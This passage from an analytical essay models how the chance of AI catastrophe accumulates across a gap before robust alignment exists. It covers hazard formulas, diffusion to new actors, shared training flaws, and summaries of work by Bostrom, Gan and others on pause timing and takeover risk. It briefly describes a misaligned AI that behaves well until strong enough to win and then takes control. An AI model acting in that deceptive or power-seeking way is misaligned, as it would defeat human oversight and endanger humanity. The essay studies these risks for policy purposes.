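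Over a short period of Δt years, one actor avoids a catastrophe with a probability of about 1 − λΔt. To get through the gap safely, all N actors have to do this in each of the W ÷ Δt periods. As the periods get shorter, the chance that they all succeed approaches exp(−λNW), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

P = 1 − exp(−λNW)

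N × W is the number of actor-years. The table uses five actors and a hazard rate of 2% per actor-year, both chosen only for illustration.

| Gap | Actor-years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 | 5% |
| 2 years | 10 | 18% |
| 10 years | 50 | 63% |

While the cumulative risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the length of the gap. As the gap gets longer, each extra year adds less risk, because the catastrophe may already have happened.

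By the same formula, to keep the total risk at 10%, the hazard of all actors combined can average 21% a year in a six-month gap, about 5% in a two-year gap and about 1% in a ten-year gap. Precautions that are adequate for a six-month gap would therefore have to be about 20 times as effective for a ten-year gap.

### When more actors join

The number of actors is unlikely to stay at five. Suppose that after a diffusion lag of one year, five more join every year, spread evenly through the year. For gaps longer than the lag:

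actor-years = 5W + 2.5 × (W − 1)²

The first term covers the original five, and the second covers the newcomers. By the end of the gap there are 5 × (W − 1) newcomers, and on average each has held dangerous AI for half the time since the lag ended.

| Gap | Five actors throughout | Five more each year after a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 5% |
| 2 years | 18% | 22% |
| 10 years | 63% | 99% |

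Exposure grows roughly with the square of the gap's length when the gap is long. Newcomers account for a fifth of the actor-years in the two-year gap and four-fifths in the ten-year gap. Doubling the gap from 10 to 20 years almost quadruples the actor-years, from about 250 to about 1,000.

The invented timeline of Developers A and B follows the same pattern. At 2% per actor-year, the cumulative risk reaches 8% by July 2032, when ten more actors gain the ability. It reaches 36% by the end of the gap 18 months later.

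Newcomers may be less dangerous than the leaders, since their models are older and defenders have had time to prepare. If each newcomer had a tenth of the original hazard, the ten-year risk would be 75% instead of 99%. But a published model can have far more than five new users a year. A thousand users with a hazard of 0.01% each add as much risk per year as the original five.

### A hazard that falls

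The basic formula assumes that nobody learns anything during the gap. Amodei's objection to comparing AI development with repeated rolls of a die is partly that developers do learn, so the hazard should fall. Suppose it falls continuously at a rate of 0.5 a year, which takes off about 39% each year. With five actors throughout, the cumulative hazard, which replaces λNW in the formula, is:

H = λN × (1 − exp(−0.5W)) ÷ 0.5

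If the hazard starts at 0.1 per year and decays at a rate of 0.5 per year, the cumulative hazard H never exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so even an endless gap gives a risk of only 18%. Two-thirds of that risk comes in the first two years. After ten years almost none of it remains, even though robust alignment may still be decades away.

If five new actors also join each year, the limit rises to 36%. If the number of actors grows faster than each one's hazard falls, there is no limit below 100%. For example, if the number of actors doubles every year while each one's hazard falls by 39%, the combined hazard grows by 21% a year, and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

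### A hazard that rises with ability

More capable AI can also make each actor more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this together with the effect of safety research. Its main inputs are example figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which supposes that a full-speed takeoff by three companies lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in irreversible AI takeover. A cap on each company's risk, enforced by independent assessors, would cut that chance to about 40%.

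In Gan's model, the combined hazard at full speed rises from about 0.5% a month at the start of takeoff to a level equivalent to a 70% chance of catastrophe in a single month at the end. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The average hazard over a gap like this is therefore a poor guide to the danger in any particular month, and an extra month adds much more hazard at the end than at the beginning.

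The model distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard builds up for as long as an AI system of a given ability exists. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger system, however quickly developers make it. The basic formula contains only state hazard. If all hazard were step hazard, the risk would depend on how far capabilities advanced before the gap closed, and the length of the gap would have no direct effect. A shorter gap can therefore be more dangerous when AI speeds up capability research more than safety research.

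A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Gan derives the net benefit of a short pause, per month:

benefit = m × A − w

Here m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard while development is paused. At the start of takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. From about month 16, a one-month pause raises it, because the existing models are very dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

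The benefit of slowing down depends on safety research working. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if everything learned carries over to stronger models, and to about 31% if half of it is lost. If safety research achieves nothing, stretching the takeoff from 18 to 30 months by limiting capability research raises the risk by about five percentage points.

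The model also implies a minimum time for safety work. If all computing power goes to safety, the hazard halves every 2.9 months. Getting the final model's hazard below about 5% a month for all three companies together takes at least 17 months. A stricter limit of 0.1% a month would take about 34 months by the same calculation, and both times double if safety research is half as productive. Gan chose the productivity figure to reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess of 40%, so these times are no more reliable than that guess.

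### Failures with a shared cause

Companies train their models in similar ways, so if one company's method produces a dangerous AI, the others' methods may too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard methods are flawed and the hazard is 20% per actor-year, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average hazard is still 2%, but the results differ:

| Gap | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
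|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 4% |
| 2 years | 18% | 9% |
| 10 years | 63% | 10% |

If the flaw exists, catastrophe is almost certain over ten years with five actors. But the total risk can't exceed 10%, the probability that the flaw exists, however long the gap lasts, because there is no catastrophe without the flaw. For the same average hazard, uncertainty about a cause that all actors share always makes the total risk lower than the basic formula gives. Adding actors also raises the total risk less, since a sixth company with the same flaw mostly brings forward a disaster that the first five would have caused anyway.

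With a shared flaw, most of the risk comes early in the gap, so shortening the gap from ten years to two would reduce the risk only from 10% to 9%. Two years without a catastrophe would lower the chance that the flaw exists from 10% to 1.5%. But this reasoning fails for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because the early years would be quiet whether or not the flaw existed.

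Real risks are probably a mixture of independent and shared ones. Misalignment is likely to have shared causes, whereas terrorist groups choose their targets and make their mistakes more independently. If half of the average hazard is independent and half comes from a shared flaw that has the same 10% chance of existing, the ten-year risk is 45%.

### When one system decides the outcome

The first superintelligence, aligned or not, might be able to stop everyone else from building another. If it did, the years after that would add nothing to the risk, even if human researchers would have needed decades more to develop robust alignment.

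Suppose one developer holds dangerous AI for six months at the illustrative risk of 2% a year, then launches a superintelligence that has a 30% chance of being misaligned and takes control whether or not it is aligned. The total risk is 31%, whether alignment research needed one more year or fifty. The length of the gap still matters indirectly, because a developer who launches with fifty years of work undone is probably taking a risk well above 30%. But the best way to reduce that risk is to do more safety work before the launch, and the developer's lead limits how much of that work it can do.

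### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long to delay launching superintelligence if the only aim is to give people alive today the most expected years of life.

He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person would live another 40 years. If superintelligence is launched successfully, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives a longer average life whenever the risk of failure is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

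Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk today is p₀ and safety work removes a fraction g of it every year, the risk after t years is p₀ × exp(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The expected remaining years of life are:

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ exp(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

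t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. If the initial risk is 50% and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, by which time the risk is about 3%. These are some of the recommended delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
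|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough because the work is soon done. It is often better not to wait when progress is very slow, because people would die during the wait while the risk hardly changed.

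A second version of the model lets the speed of safety progress vary. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. He assumes the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three and a half months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and at 2% a year after that. This version also gives less weight to years far in the future. If AGI were available now and the risk fell at 5% a year in the five-year phase, the recommended pause would be 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

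### Why these delays are not estimates of the gap

Bostrom recommends launching when further waiting would lose more expected life than it saves, which can be long before AI is safe. At his assumed rates, an initial risk of 50% is still 26% after the recommended wait of 1.3 years, and an initial risk of 80% is still 32% after the recommended 6.3 years.

If robust alignment means a risk of 1% or less, his rates imply that getting there from 50% would take about 155 years, because the yearly reduction in risk slows to 2%. At a constant reduction of 10% a year it would take 37 years, and at 50% less than 6. He made these rates up to explore the model, and the 155 years come almost entirely from his assumption about the last phase.

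The model also assumes a single launch, so nobody else launches while the developer waits. If several actors could launch during the gap, waiting is dangerous too. If rivals add a hazard of 10% a year, as five actors do at the illustrative rate, and a successful launch by the careful developer would end that danger, the yearly death rate before launch, m₀, rises from 0.025 to 0.125. For an initial risk of 50%, the recommended wait then drops from 9.4 years to zero if the risk falls by 10% a year, and from 3.9 years to 1.7 if it falls by 50% a year.

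The developer would then accept a 50% risk today because waiting for a safer launch looks even worse. An agreement that removed most of the danger from rivals would make the long wait worthwhile again. Bostrom considers a leader that uses its lead to take precautions, and sees it as an advantage that this pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. His paper also models a smaller danger, in which ordinary mortality doubles once AGI is possible. This shortens the pause for an initial risk of 80% from 6.3 years to 2.6.

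The result doesn't depend on counting only people alive today. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of deploying AGI against the other dangers that build up during a delay. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If the risk from AGI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the only aim is that humanity survives, the best wait is about 38 years when all other dangers add up to 0.1% a year. If rivals raise that to 10% a year, the best wait is three months. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reaches the same general conclusion, that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of all the others.

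Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought selfish actors should accept even higher risks. This is worrying when several actors gamble separately, because the risks accumulate. If five developers each accept an independent 3% risk, the total risk is about 14%.

The main moral objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and adds that the models don't by themselves support any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

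### How much the last few months can achieve

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how fast a funder should spend on safety when nobody knows the date of AGI. Their model also has one decisive event, but two of its parameters are relevant to the gap.

One is the shape of the success curve. The chance that AGI goes well depends on preparedness, S, which combines safety research with influence over AI developers:

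chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−l × (S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and l sets how steep the curve is. In the medium case, l is 0.1 and the chance of success would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022. Raising the chance from 10% to 50% takes 22 units of preparedness, and going from 50% to 99% takes another 46. If preparedness grew steadily, the world would reach even odds in about a third of the time it needed to reach 99%. Estimates of the gap can therefore differ by a factor of three because one person is estimating the time to even odds and another the time to 99%. In the hard case, which starts at 4%, just reaching even odds takes 64 units.

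The other parameter is a warning period, which is how far behind a less careful developer would be if the leader had AGI and held it back for safety reasons. Cook guesses half a year, with a range from one month to two years. This lead time agrees fairly well with the leads Amodei describes.

In Cook's model, a six-month warning in which funders spend 10% of their money makes the expected outcome 36% better than no warning. A year's warning with twice the spending makes it 56% better, so the second six months help less than the first. Cook also expects that doubling the research budget would yield 23% more new research in normal times but only about 4% more during the warning. If that is right, safety work needs to start well before the gap does. He admits he thought about each parameter for "at least five minutes", "sometimes no more", so the exact percentages mean little.

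### The published ranges in the formula

Estimates of the gap run from four months in *AI 2027* to decades, which is how long MIRI wants a halt to be able to last. Few sources state a hazard rate. The AI Futures Project comes closest, translating a 40% takeover risk shared among three companies into roughly 1% per company per month, or 12% per company per year. The arithmetic holds if the risk is spread over 18 months. If precautions stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same 40% would be about 0.6% per company per month.

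Its estimate for a full-speed takeoff, a 75% risk over 18 months, implies a combined hazard of 0.92 a year, or 31% per actor-year. At the low end, the median expert's forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a combined hazard of about 0.002 a year if AI progress is rapid. The table applies these rates to gaps of four different lengths, with the number of actors held constant.

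| Combined hazard per year | 4 months | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (Forecasting Research Institute's median expert) | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.06 (three actors at the illustrative 2%) | 2% | 11% | 45% | 70% |
| 0.36 (three companies at 1% a month) | 11% | 51% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 0.92 (AI Futures Project, full speed) | 27% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

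A 20-year gap in the top row is less dangerous than a four-month gap in either of the bottom two. The top row's hazard is probably too low, though, because it averages over all the years to 2050, including any before dangerous AI exists, and counts only catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The bottom row makes little sense beyond two years, because a takeoff at that speed would be over by then. The hazard and the length of the gap are connected, because a gap can last ten years without a superintelligence only if somebody slows development down, and whoever does that will usually lower the hazard too.

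Gan also cites lower forecasts, such as a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If all of that risk fell within an 18-month takeoff by three companies, the hazard would be between 1% and 6% per actor-year, a range that includes the illustrative 2%.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from the illustrative case with newcomers, in which the risk is 22% over two years and 99% over ten. The upper limits for the number of actors are invented, because there seem to be no published estimates.

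| Input | Range | Risk over 2 years | Risk over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per actor-year | 0.04% to 31% | 0.5% to 98% | 10% to over 99% |
| Yearly fall in the hazard | 64% to none | 9% to 22% | 12% to 99% |
| New actors each year | 0 to 50 | 18% to 50% | 63% to over 99% |
| Actors at the start | 3 to 10 | 16% to 36% | 99% or more |
| Diffusion lag | 1 year to 2 months | 22% to 31% | 99% or more |

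The lowest hazard is the expert panel's figure divided among five actors. The 64% comes from extending Gan's monthly rate of safety progress over a year.

The hazard rate has the most influence on cumulative risk, since its highest value is nearly 800 times its lowest. The length of the gap is second, and has almost as much influence if the technology spreads. Lengthening the gap from 4 months to 20 years multiplies the actor-years by 60 if the number of actors is fixed, and by about 600 if five new actors join each year. In the illustrative case, the longer gap raises the risk from 3% to over 99%.

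How fast the hazard falls comes third. It has a moderate effect over two years but can decide the outcome over ten. The number of new actors matters more than the number at the start, especially in a long gap. The diffusion lag is the best-measured input but matters least. Once a gap lasts many years, the risk depends much more on how many others catch up than on whether they take two months or twelve.

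### When a long gap makes catastrophe nearly certain

Catastrophe becomes nearly certain only if the combined hazard keeps adding up for as long as the gap lasts. If the hazard falls fast enough, the cumulative risk levels off, so a gap of fifty years may be little worse than one of ten. The hazard also has to be real in almost every scenario one considers possible. Someone who sees a 30% chance that current training methods are good enough to prevent a takeover can't put the risk of a takeover above 70%, however long researchers need to prove that the methods work.

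The dangerous case is a long gap without restraint, in which developers keep publishing the weights of more capable models, the number of users grows faster than the risk from each user falls, and lessons from one generation of models don't work on the next. Even at a tenth of the AI Futures Project's figure of 1% risk per company per month, three companies would create a cumulative risk of 30% over ten years.

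A long gap is much less dangerous if few people ever build the dangerous systems, and the total risk could be far lower than in a race even if the gap is longer. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A. Spread over about ten years, that averages 1.6% a year for the whole world, less than a fiftieth of the yearly hazard in the full-speed takeoff.

If MIRI's researchers are right that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will probably kill everyone, even a gap of a few months is long enough for disaster. The length of the gap would then mainly determine how long governments would need to stop anyone from building it.
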